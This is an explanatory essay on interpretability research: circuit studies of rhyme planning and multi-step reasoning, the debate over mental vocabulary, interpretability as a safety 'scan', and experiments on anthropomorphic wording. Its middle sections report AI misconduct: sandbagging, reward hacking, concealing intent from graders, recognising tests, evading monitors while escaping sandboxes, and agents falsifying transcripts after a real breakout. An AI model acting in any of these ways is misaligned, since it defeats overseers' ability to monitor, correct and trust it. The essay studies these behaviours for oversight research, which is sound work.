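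Maar and colleagues compared the lines with chance, whereas Hanna and Ameisen compared steered lines with unsteered ones and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme in both cases. That steering may have hidden a modest effect of the words themselves. Both studies tested mostly for rhyme sounds, and a model can carry a sound forward without having chosen a word.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) adds a further complication, because it found rhyme information at a position where some models didn't use it. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from activations at the line break. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, these probes worked clearly better than probes placed just after the line break. The researchers then replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a prompt with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, in up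 to 63% of samples from five pairs of prompts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed, because they kept relying on the last word of the first line. Attention had apparently copied the rhyme information to the line break in these models too.

This weakens the case for universal planning. Steering the last word of the first line is a bit like replacing "fright" with "pain" in the prompt. A model will rhyme with the new word whether it plans or improvises. Intervening at the line break is more informative, and Maar and colleagues saw a pronounced effect there in only two models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. So the mechanism reported for Claude probably exists in some other models, but many models rhyme without it. Most of these studies found that signs of planning increase with model size, and the largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how much today's leading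 models plan.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Anthropic's claim that Claude takes several reasoning steps has stronger support. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that the state is Texas or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it named things that were not capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that are not US states also worked, though some of these swaps needed a stronger intervention.

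The swap is convincing evidence of two-step reasoning because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced Sacramento. But the graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", and the technical paper says that the two-step reasoning "coexists alongside 'shortcut' reasoning", so on this prompt the model apparently combines facts and also relies on a memorised link. Anthropic's public article omits the shortcut and says that the model combines facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response".

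Anthropic also wrote of features representing "Dallas is in Texas". The technical diagram has features for Dallas, features for Texas and an arrow between them, which means only that activity in one group raises activity in the other. The public wording makes the diagram look like a list of Claude's beliefs, because "Dallas is in Texas" is a sentence that can be true or false and that a person can believe.

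### Thinking about an illness, and thinking between languages

A medical example shows what Lindsey and colleagues mean when they say, in their own quotation marks, that a model is "thinking about" something. They described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and had the model choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model asked about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem, the other diagnosis it had represented.

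In this example, the model is "thinking about" an illness in the sense that features for the illness are active and affect the answer, although nobody has named it. This is a modest sense of the phrase, and researchers can test whether it applies.

Anthropic suggested that Claude has a universal "language of thought", a term philosophers use for the idea that people think in an inner language with its own vocabulary and grammar. The claim rests on the experiment in which researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in three languages. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model answered each prompt with a synonym in that prompt's language. They had to set the new features to six times their normal strength to get this result.

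This shows that some parts of the computation work across languages, much as a shared vocabulary would, but it doesn't show whether the model has an inner grammar. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. English also had a privileged role as the default output language, which the public article doesn't mention.

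### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers by a method that schools don't teach. On 36 + 59, one path estimated the size of the answer and another worked out its last digit. The first led to a feature for sums near 92. The second used a feature that was active when a number ending in 6 was added to one ending in 9, and led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

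The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960, and the model predicted the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore uses the same addition feature in texts that don't look like sums.

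Anthropic's researchers also asked the model how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. In this single published exchange, the explanation didn't match the researchers' graph of the model's computation. They think this is because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums by whatever method reduced its errors. Anthropic told the public that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its own strategies. That wording goes further than the observed mismatch, because it suggests that Claude could have observed its own computation but didn't.

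Because of this mismatch, people can't rely on a model's own explanation of how it reached an answer, however sensible it sounds.

### Working backwards from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues next asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it couldn't work out directly. The user claimed to have calculated the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5.

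In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the multiplication by 5 that came next. Suppressing either number's features moved the model away from 0.8. The researchers also varied the suggested answer, and each time the model produced steps that led to it. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model got the right answer whatever the user suggested. The evidence that the model worked backwards is strong, and much of it doesn't depend on feature labels, because anyone can change the hint and read the result.

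The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", and Anthropic publicly described the model's argument as "designed to agree with the user". But the experiments don't identify a motive. In the technical paper, the researchers say they can't explain why the model attended to the hint. They guess that features for sycophancy or for using hints might be involved, but the graph doesn't show this because it treats attention as fixed. They add that the example was somewhat artificial and that they had a clear idea in advance of what they would find.

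### Known answers and introspection

The technical paper makes stronger claims about Claude's self-knowledge than the public article does. Lindsey and colleagues report signs of "primitive 'metacognitive' circuits" that let the model know the extent of its own knowledge. They asked it which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. The model answered "Basketball" for Jordan and said it could find no record of Batkin.

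The graphs suggest that features for being unable to answer are active by default whenever a user talks to the assistant. Features for Michael Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress this default. When the researchers turned on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport for him, such as chess. When they turned these features down for Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical".

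Other results fit this explanation less well. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and many of the interventions needed strengths far above normal. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The "known answer" features may detect familiar names and have little to do with whether the model has the answer. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of these features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The researchers leave open whether the mechanism involves any deeper awareness. A later interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, found that recent models can assess their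 confidence in their own knowledge and base decisions on it, but its evidence is behavioural and doesn't identify a mechanism.

Anthropic has since tested self-knowledge more directly. Researchers injected an activation pattern for a concept such as "bread" while the model was doing something unrelated, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings, and that older Claude models did much worse. This test is better than asking about arithmetic because the researchers can check the model's answer against what they injected.

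A success still shows only that the model can sometimes detect and name a change in its activations. David Cox of IBM Research says in IBM's *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts* that he isn't entirely surprised that a model can monitor its own processes if doing so helps with its task, and he doubts that people should be "philosophizing too hard" about it yet. Quanta Magazine's editors also seem unsure how literally to take the result. Their *What's up in Large language models* page lists a November 2026 article whose headline is a question about whether models "Know Their Own Thoughts", while the summary puts "thoughts" in quotation marks.

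### The dispute over mental words

Critics argue that this vocabulary assumes what researchers are supposed to find out. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, say that even experts do this when they use verbs that imply understanding or agency. It is easy to do because the subject of a verb such as "say" looks like an intentional speaker. "Claude plans" likewise presents Claude as a planner before anyone has looked at the evidence.

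People also readily attribute minds to things. In a classic experiment, viewers watched triangles and circles move about a screen and described chases, fights and escapes. In the 1960s, users credited the simple chatbot ELIZA with empathy. Freire and colleagues argue that better chatbots may strengthen this effect. People normally treat fluent language as a sign of thought, and language models produce it whether or not they think.

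This argument is weaker for the rhyme and Dallas experiments, where the evidence comes from changing activations and doesn't depend on the poem being impressive. But the labels researchers give features can still suggest a resemblance to people. Calling a feature "known answer" describes it in terms of knowledge, and "active for familiar names" might have fitted the Karpathy example better.

Defenders of mental terms reply that the alternatives aren't neutral. In *Against LLM Reductionism*, Grunewald (2023) accepts that there is some truth in calling a language model "just" autocomplete. But he thinks the phrase also implies other things, for example that the model only memorises and can't deal with anything new. The Sacramento result is a good reason to reject the claim that it only memorises. A writer who replaces "reasoning" with "word prediction" can therefore mislead readers too.

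Some defenders define the terms by what a system does. An essay by James Somers in The New Yorker, as described in Cal Newport's *When it Comes to AI*, starts by defining thinking as using a compressed model of the world to predict what will happen. Somers finds that next-token prediction resembles this. The definition is clear but probably too broad, since a weather-forecasting program also fits it.

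The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people may treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals when this is the most effective way to predict and explain it, a strategy he called the intentional stance. Chess players do this when they assume that a program wants to protect its queen. The statement "Claude plans to end on 'rabbit'" also helps with prediction, because it leads one to expect that the whole line will change when researchers remove the plan. Freire and colleagues accept that models can support "as-if" descriptions of goals, memory and inference, but treat understanding and consciousness as separate questions that need their own evidence.

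"Plans" is easier to defend than "thinks" because researchers have stated what a model must do to count as planning. Gemma-2-2B failed their test on the same couplet for which Claude 3.5 Haiku showed evidence of a plan, so "plans" can be true of one model and false of another. Anthropic hasn't said what a language model would have to lack for "thinks" to be the wrong word.

Even when a verb like "plans" or "thinks" fits, it can be unclear what is doing the planning or thinking. Joshua Batson compared Claude to a book that contradicts itself to warn against assuming that a single Claude produces every answer. In the addition experiment, for example, one mechanism produced 95, but the model had learned in a different way to produce the explanation about carrying the 1, and nothing guarantees that the two agree. Jack Lindsey, who led the 2025 study, sees such gaps as a safety problem. In Transformer's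 *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, he worries that "one part of the model's 'brain'" might do something dangerous without another part knowing.

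## Trials of interpretability as a diagnostic scan

Asking a model whether it is safe gives only weak evidence if one part of the model could prepare something dangerous while another gives reassuring answers. Amodei compares it to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which can be informative but is obviously unreliable. The "brain scan" in his April 2025 essay is meant to be more reliable. He describes a check-up that would very probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users bypass a model's safeguards.

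### Forecasts and policy

Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5–10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The dates are compatible, since a company can aim for something sooner than its chief executive would bet on it. But he didn't explain how to count the problems a scan misses, and without that count nobody can tell whether Anthropic has reached its goal.

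Amodei considered interpretability urgent because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he found it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He asked governments to help the research advance in time. He wanted them to require AI companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, but not to require the scans themselves yet, because it was unclear what a law could make companies do. He also wanted them to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. If democracies had a lead of one or two years, he argued, they could use part of it to get an "AI MRI" working before the most powerful models arrived.

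Amodei's case for export controls depends heavily on the MRI comparison, while his case for disclosure doesn't, since a company can describe its tests however poor they are. A two-year lead helps only if the scanner is nearly ready, because nobody would need the extra time if it already worked, and two years would make little difference if it were fifty years away. Calling the goal an MRI makes the short wait sound plausible, because engineers know how to build MRI scanners. Amodei has other reasons for export controls, which he had long supported. He also admits in a footnote that he is "quite skeptical" that companies would slow down even within democratic countries, so the extra time might not go to interpretability.

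Another footnote undermines the medical comparison. Doctors can repeat an MRI to follow a treatment without making the tumour harder to see, but Amodei warns developers against scanning a model too often. He wants interpretability to be an independent check on training, like exam questions that the students haven't seen. If developers train a model directly on scan results, the model may learn to pass the scan and keep the problem. Even if they only look at the results and then adjust the training, each adjustment brings a little information about the scan into the training. The error rate of an AI scan would therefore depend on how often the developer had already used it, as well as on how good the method was.

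### What a clean result is worth

Doctors judge a diagnostic test by its sensitivity, which is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of people without the disease whom it flags. Judging a scan for language models would require the same two rates, measured on models with and without a hidden problem.

In an example with invented figures, 10% of models have a hidden problem and the scan has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the problem and 900 don't. The scan wrongly flags 45 of the 900 and clears the other 855. The chance that a cleared model has the problem depends on how many of the 100 the scan misses.

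| Sensitivity | Problems caught | Problems missed | Chance of a problem after a clean result | Chance of a problem after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 80 / 935 ≈ 8.6% | 20 / 65 ≈ 31% |
| 95% | 95 | 5 | 5 / 860 ≈ 0.6% | 95 / 140 ≈ 68% |

In general, if *p* is the chance of a problem before the scan, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance of a problem after a clean result is

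$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

With the weaker scan, a clean result lowers the chance of a problem only from 10% to 8.6%, while an alarm triples it. A scan that misses four problems in five can therefore still be worth running, as long as nobody takes a clean result to mean there is no problem.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues similarly warned that a clean result from their own method would justify only a "very modest update". That is about what one should expect from a method that gave them satisfying insight on a quarter of the prompts they tried. They hadn't tried the method on a set of models with known problems, so that quarter is not a sensitivity of 25%.

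Measuring a scan's sensitivity would take many models. If the true sensitivity is 95%, the chance that the scan finds every one of *n* independent problems is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 59. A developer would therefore need 59 successes in a row to show, at the usual 5% significance threshold, that the scan catches more than 95% of such problems. Nobody can open up a language model afterwards to find the correct diagnosis, as surgeons could for MRI, so researchers plant problems on purpose and see whether other people can find them.

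### Searching for a planted goal

Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this type, an auditing game, in early 2025. Its researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. The flaws included a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model put chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams who didn't know about the training then investigated the model, and three of them identified its hidden goal. Amodei cited the game as practical experience with diagnosis, and wrote that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively.

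The fourth team failed; it had only an ordinary paying customer's access to the model, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights, March '25*. The successful teams could look inside the model, but they could also search its training data, so the contest doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. In a follow-up, researchers who already knew the answer compared eight techniques. Searching the data and examining sparse autoencoder features worked best, although keyword searches of the data required knowing what to look for. Some techniques that needed no access to the model's internals also did well. One was to have the model play a different character, which drew on the same knowledge but didn't tend to keep the secret.

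Anthropic had specifically trained the model to conceal its goal, which probably made the game harder than a real audit. But the game was probably easier in another way, because the researchers had planted the goal partly through documents written for the purpose, and these left a clearer trail than real training data would. A bad habit in a commercial model might come from a million slightly unhelpful examples with nothing obvious in common. The game also used only one model, which did have a problem, so it couldn't measure how often teams would wrongly suspect a model without one.

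In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. One group of researchers prepared five models, only some of which sandbagged, and another group tried to tell which ones did but couldn't do so reliably. A little extra training on the task brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, which made them look like sandbaggers.

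In January 2026 Anthropic tested whether its pre-release audits could catch models trained to sabotage the company, and concluded that they "can catch an overt saboteur". The restriction to overt saboteurs is a large limitation, because the brain scan is mainly supposed to catch models that behave well in front of the auditors.

Newer tools have removed one weakness of the 2025 game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from beginning to end. Agents that could read sentences describing the model's activations did better than agents that could not, and they could succeed even without access to the training data. Their success is better evidence for reading internals than the human teams' success was. The method can also raise false alarms, because its training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the descriptions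 to be true. The researchers therefore checked their case studies by other means, such as changing the prompt.

### Features against simpler detectors

A doctor who suspects a specific disease often orders a cheap test for it instead of a scan. The equivalent for a language model is a linear probe trained to detect one known problem. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of probes and sparse autoencoders. The task was to detect from a model's activations whether a user's request was harmful, including when it used tricks unlike any in the training examples.

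The probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar tricks. No single autoencoder feature did nearly as well. About twenty features combined could match the probes on familiar kinds of request, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders on conversations closed about half the gap. Part of the difficulty was that the autoencoders' reconstructions left out some information that was useful for this task. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

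This result weakens the case for using features to detect known problems, but it is weaker evidence about unknown ones. Training a probe requires examples of the problem, such as harmful requests, and nobody can collect examples of a problem they haven't thought of. A list of features might, in principle, contain an entry that prompts an auditor to investigate, as happened in the auditing game. Detecting Amodei's "wide range of issues" requires this ability to find unknown problems, which is much harder to score than detecting known ones.

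The control tests on untrained networks also matter less here than they do for scientific claims. A probe that picks up a word typical of harmful requests is poor evidence that the model represents harm, but it may still detect those requests well. It could fail if users change their approach and the word is no longer typical, so the DeepMind team was right to measure performance on unfamiliar requests.

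Companies have started to offer such alarms for large-scale use. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that the probes can detect it in real time. That signal is enough for monitoring, but it doesn't establish the title's claim that models know when they are reward hacking. A model's activations could differ when it cheats even if it doesn't know it is cheating.

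### Interpretability in system cards

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, a long document about the model's abilities and safety tests. Since 2025 Anthropic has used interpretability in some of these tests, and those tests are the closest thing so far to a scan of a commercial model before release.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the most persuasive example. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that corresponded to being tested and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate then rose to about 8%.

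This was a real success, because a behavioural test alone would have missed the misalignment. The researchers made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test, then found the misalignment with ordinary behavioural tests. A method that worked like a brain scan would have found it in the activations. The 8% is also hard to interpret as a rate for normal use, because it comes from an altered model in situations that Anthropic had designed to elicit misaligned behaviour, and the change removed only part of the model's ability to recognise tests.

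Researchers later examined the activations more directly. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which their sentences about the model's activations described it as believing it was being tested, although the model hadn't written this. One of Anthropic's 2026 system cards has a section on "white-box" analysis, which uses a model's internals. The section covers large-scale monitoring of activations during training, among other topics.

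The findings for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026, most resemble a diagnosis. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, summarises them in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. While the model was doing something it shouldn't, Anthropic's tools detected features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. In one training episode, the model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the program grading it but put none of this in its written notes, so an auditor who read only the notes would have missed it. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic described the final model as "greatly improved".

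Two months later Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was "aware that these actions are transgressive". In this case researchers saw the behaviour first, and the activations helped them explain it. The explanation is a reverse inference of the kind that caused problems for neuroscientists. A feature for transgression could be active because the model represents its own action as forbidden, or because the situation involves somebody breaking a rule. To tell these apart, researchers could check how often the feature is active when the model is helping to write a crime novel, or fixing a security flaw with full permission. These checks would also let them begin to estimate a false-alarm rate.

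The system cards fall far short of providing the two rates that a hospital would ask for. They offer case studies, some of them well checked, of particular behaviours in particular models. These show that the tools found something, but not how much they would have found if there had been more to find.

### The position in December 2026

Developers currently rely much more on reading what models write than on reading their activations. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read it and flag problems. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a May 2026 report based partly on 25 expert interviews, found that existing oversight methods largely worked for the models of the time. But it identified more than twenty ways these methods could become less effective, and judged that newer methods were not yet mature enough to compensate.

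Some of that loss has now happened. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report of 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng Tech, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models get more intelligent.

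AISI also measured how well a monitor does when it sees only a model's actions. It told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers let AI agents work. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off the monitor, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Ifeng Tech reports that the model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and that it refused to try in 64% of the runs. The 45% excludes those refusals. Counting them, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

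The 45% is not quite a miss rate, because an attempt that failed by itself counts in the monitor's favour. Still, it is a figure for a defined task, with a comparison over time, and it is getting worse. A brain scan would need figures at least this specific before a regulator could rely on it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published the same day, says that many monitoring techniques are new and that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

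Lindsey says his team at Anthropic changed direction partly because activations become more important if written reasoning becomes less informative. The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations. Evaluation is the step that would produce error rates. Lindsey also describes a growing need for "forensic investigation" after models have misbehaved, including in cyberattacks on real people and systems. Trying to establish the cause after harm is done is useful work, and it probably describes what the tools do well at present better than the MRI metaphor, which implies finding a disease while there is still time to treat it.

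Investigators don't always get to use these tools, even after an incident. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The words "activation" and "interpretability" don't appear in METR's 91-page report. Their absence doesn't prove that nobody looked at the activations, but METR also reported that it had no way to query the main model involved.

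Henry thinks that the model "looked unreadable because it went unread", and he is partly right. He also quotes another explanation from Nanda and colleagues, who wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". These behaviours involve large models that work for a long time in complicated environments and write a great deal of reasoning. An attribution graph for one word of a rhyme is little help in explaining what hundreds of agents do over several days.

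Researchers have built detectors for a few named behaviours, with error rates that hold for the examples used to test them. Audits have found planted goals in a handful of models, and researchers have made some striking observations of commercial models before release. There is no general scan with a known sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Anthropic could still meet its 2027 goal if "most model problems" means most of the problems on a list written in advance. It isn't clear how the company would find out whether it had succeeded with problems that nobody has thought to list.

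## Experiments on how wording changes readers' beliefs

Critics of the labs' wording usually assume that it changes what people believe. Freire and colleagues, for example, write that descriptions of AI systems influence how people understand these systems and what roles people let them play in society. Only a few controlled experiments have tested this assumption. The results so far support it less than one might expect, but nearly all of them concern verbs such as "think" rather than comparisons to instruments such as microscopes.

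### Two versions of the same articles

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) report the experiment that most resembles reading a real developer explainer. They recruited US residents with no background in computer science and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Each person filled in a survey before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles about AI.

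Hou and colleagues took real articles about language models and edited them into two versions with the same content. The articles were an introduction from the internet company Cloudflare, a feature by Will Douglas Heaven for MIT Technology Review and OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model. A sentence about what nobody fully understands about language models referred to "how they think and make the decisions they do" in the anthropomorphic version and "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. The anthropomorphic version went to 175 readers and the other to 162. Another 381 read articles about recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests films on Netflix, also in two versions.

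The surveys covered five topics, which gave 13 measures:

- who is responsible when AI causes harm (the user, the developer or the AI system itself)
- whether people might lose control of AI
- whether AI will match or replace doctors, teachers, other experts and human company
- how far testing can make AI safe
- whether AI is good or bad for society

Hou and colleagues compared the change in each group's answers using Bayes factors, as Poldrack did for brain scans. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect. The table gives the factors for five of the 13 measures. A value of 8 means the data are eight times as likely if the wording has no effect as if it has one. Values from 3 to 10 are moderate evidence for no effect, values above 10 are strong evidence, and values between 1/3 and 3 are inconclusive.

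| Opinion | Language-model articles only | Both subjects pooled |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society | 6.64 | 8.21 |
| How far testing can make AI safe | 3.08 | 7.96 |
| How responsible the AI system is for harm | 2.82 | 7.32 |
| Whether people might lose control of AI | 1.94 | 7.14 |
| Whether AI will match human teachers | 0.63 | 1.78 |

In the pooled data, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the one about matching teachers. For the language-model articles alone, it favoured no effect on seven measures and was inconclusive on six. Readers became more positive about AI's effect on society by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, whichever version they read.

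To check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles about the dangers of AI, including one by Anthropic about models that used blackmail in simulations. These readers rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower after reading (Bayes factor in favour of a change: 147,324). Their confidence in safety testing also fell (Bayes factor about 37). Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's substance may matter more than its style.

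That seems a reasonable reading, but the check shows only that the survey can detect a large change in content, not that it can detect a small effect of wording. Even the articles about dangers, which describe AI systems that seek power and drift from their goals, produced no clear change in readers' worries about losing control. One likely reason is that the second survey asked different questions on this topic from the first. If the survey couldn't detect the effect of those articles, its failure to detect an effect from a few verbs is only weak evidence that the verbs had none.

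The Bayes factors also depend on how large an effect the researchers assumed. Hou and colleagues assumed that a typical effect would be about an eighth of the length of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. When they reran the analysis assuming effects half that size, only two of the 13 measures for the language-model articles passed the threshold of 3, down from seven. Most of the others still pointed towards no effect, but too weakly to count. The results are therefore fairly good evidence against large immediate effects, but poor evidence about small ones. Hou and colleagues say that their sample may have been too small to detect the effect, that it may build up over time, and that small shifts could matter in a very large audience. Nearly nine in ten of their readers had already used a chatbot, and many had probably been reading about AI that "thinks" for years.

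Hou and colleagues also looked for a feedback loop, in which people who read anthropomorphic language start to write it. Each reader described a picture of someone chatting with a chatbot before and after reading the articles. There was strong evidence, with a factor of 18, that the two versions of the language-model articles had the same effect on these descriptions. Readers of the articles about dangers used more anthropomorphic phrases afterwards. The researchers call the evidence for this strong, but the factor is only 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own threshold.

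### Machines, tools and companions

A second group of researchers, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), did change people's beliefs. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, they showed American adults no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines that predict the next word, one as tools with many uses and one as companions. The 470 participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

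| Capacities | Companion video | Everyone else | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 | 0.53 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 | 0.53 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.02 |
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 | 0.36 |

A half-point shift on a seven-point scale is noticeable but too small to change a sceptic's mind. Even after the companion video, people rated the emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale. The more sober machine and tool videos didn't lower the ratings, which stayed about the same as without any video.

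The companion video made people see language models as more human-like, but it didn't make them trust the models more. Trust in what the models write was lowest in this group, at 4.31, and highest after the tool video, at 4.77. In this experiment, seeing a mind in a machine didn't lead people to rely on it more, though critics often treat the first and overreliance as one problem.

In August 2025, nine months after the first study, Chen and colleagues repeated it with 604 new people and ten of the capacities. The companion video had much the same effect as before. This time the participants also answered eight hard factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta, whose replies sometimes contradicted themselves. They accepted Theta's answer about three quarters of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video made a difference only when a reply contradicted itself.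 People who had watched it accepted those answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all the groups. The benefit was modest, but it is some evidence that explaining the mechanism makes people more alert to errors.

People who had watched any video were more confident in their ratings than people who had watched none (4.95 versus 4.47), although their average ratings were nearly the same. This smaller result may matter more for developer explainers than the main finding, because an explainer can make people surer of what they think about language models without changing what they think. Participants rated their confidence in their own judgement, though, not how well researchers have established anything.

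### Why the two results are compatible

Hou and colleagues changed the wording but kept the content, while Chen and colleagues changed both. In Chen and colleagues' companion video, the narrator says that language models are "social and intelligent beings" and that talking to one is like talking to a close friend who "truly cares about you". The model appears as a robot in this video and as a box in the others. Viewers who then rated language models higher on emotion had largely believed what the narrator told them. That doesn't fully explain the effect, because it remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the video refers to.

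Chen and colleagues asked what language models are like, while Hou and colleagues asked mostly what AI will do to jobs, safety and society. A person can come to think that a chatbot has intentions and still expect human teachers to be better in twenty years. In Chen and colleagues' follow-up, the video similarly changed beliefs about the model more than it changed what people did with its answers. Nobody has yet given readers Hou's two versions of the articles and then asked them Chen's 40 questions. Doing so would show whether verbs alone can make a model seem more like a mind.

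Labs' explanations of language models combine choices of wording with claims about the models. Replacing "Claude thinks" with "Claude computes" would be the kind of edit that Hou and colleagues tested, and their results suggest that it would have little effect on readers' general opinions of AI. Saying that Claude plans its rhymes makes a claim about the model, and readers can be expected to take it as one. Omitting the memorised shortcut in the Dallas example, or the replacement model, also changes the content. If content affects readers more than wording does, these omissions probably deserve more of critics' attention than the verbs do.

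### Trust in products with "neurons"

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, come closest to testing biological vocabulary. They invented 16 AI products, including a drone, a tutor and a legal adviser, arranged them in eight pairs, and wrote an anthropomorphic and a plain description of each product. Each of 954 people saw all eight pairs, with one product in each pair described anthropomorphically and the other plainly, and chose between the two. Some chose the product they would trust for themselves, some chose the one they thought would work better for its users, and some answered both questions.

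If the wording made no difference, participants would choose the anthropomorphic descriptions about half the time. On personal trust, they did so in 2,544 of 4,985 choices (51%), which is not significantly different from half. The result is more credible because one of the researchers, the linguist Emily Bender, is a well-known critic of anthropomorphic language about AI, and the researchers write that there are many good arguments against such language and few for it.

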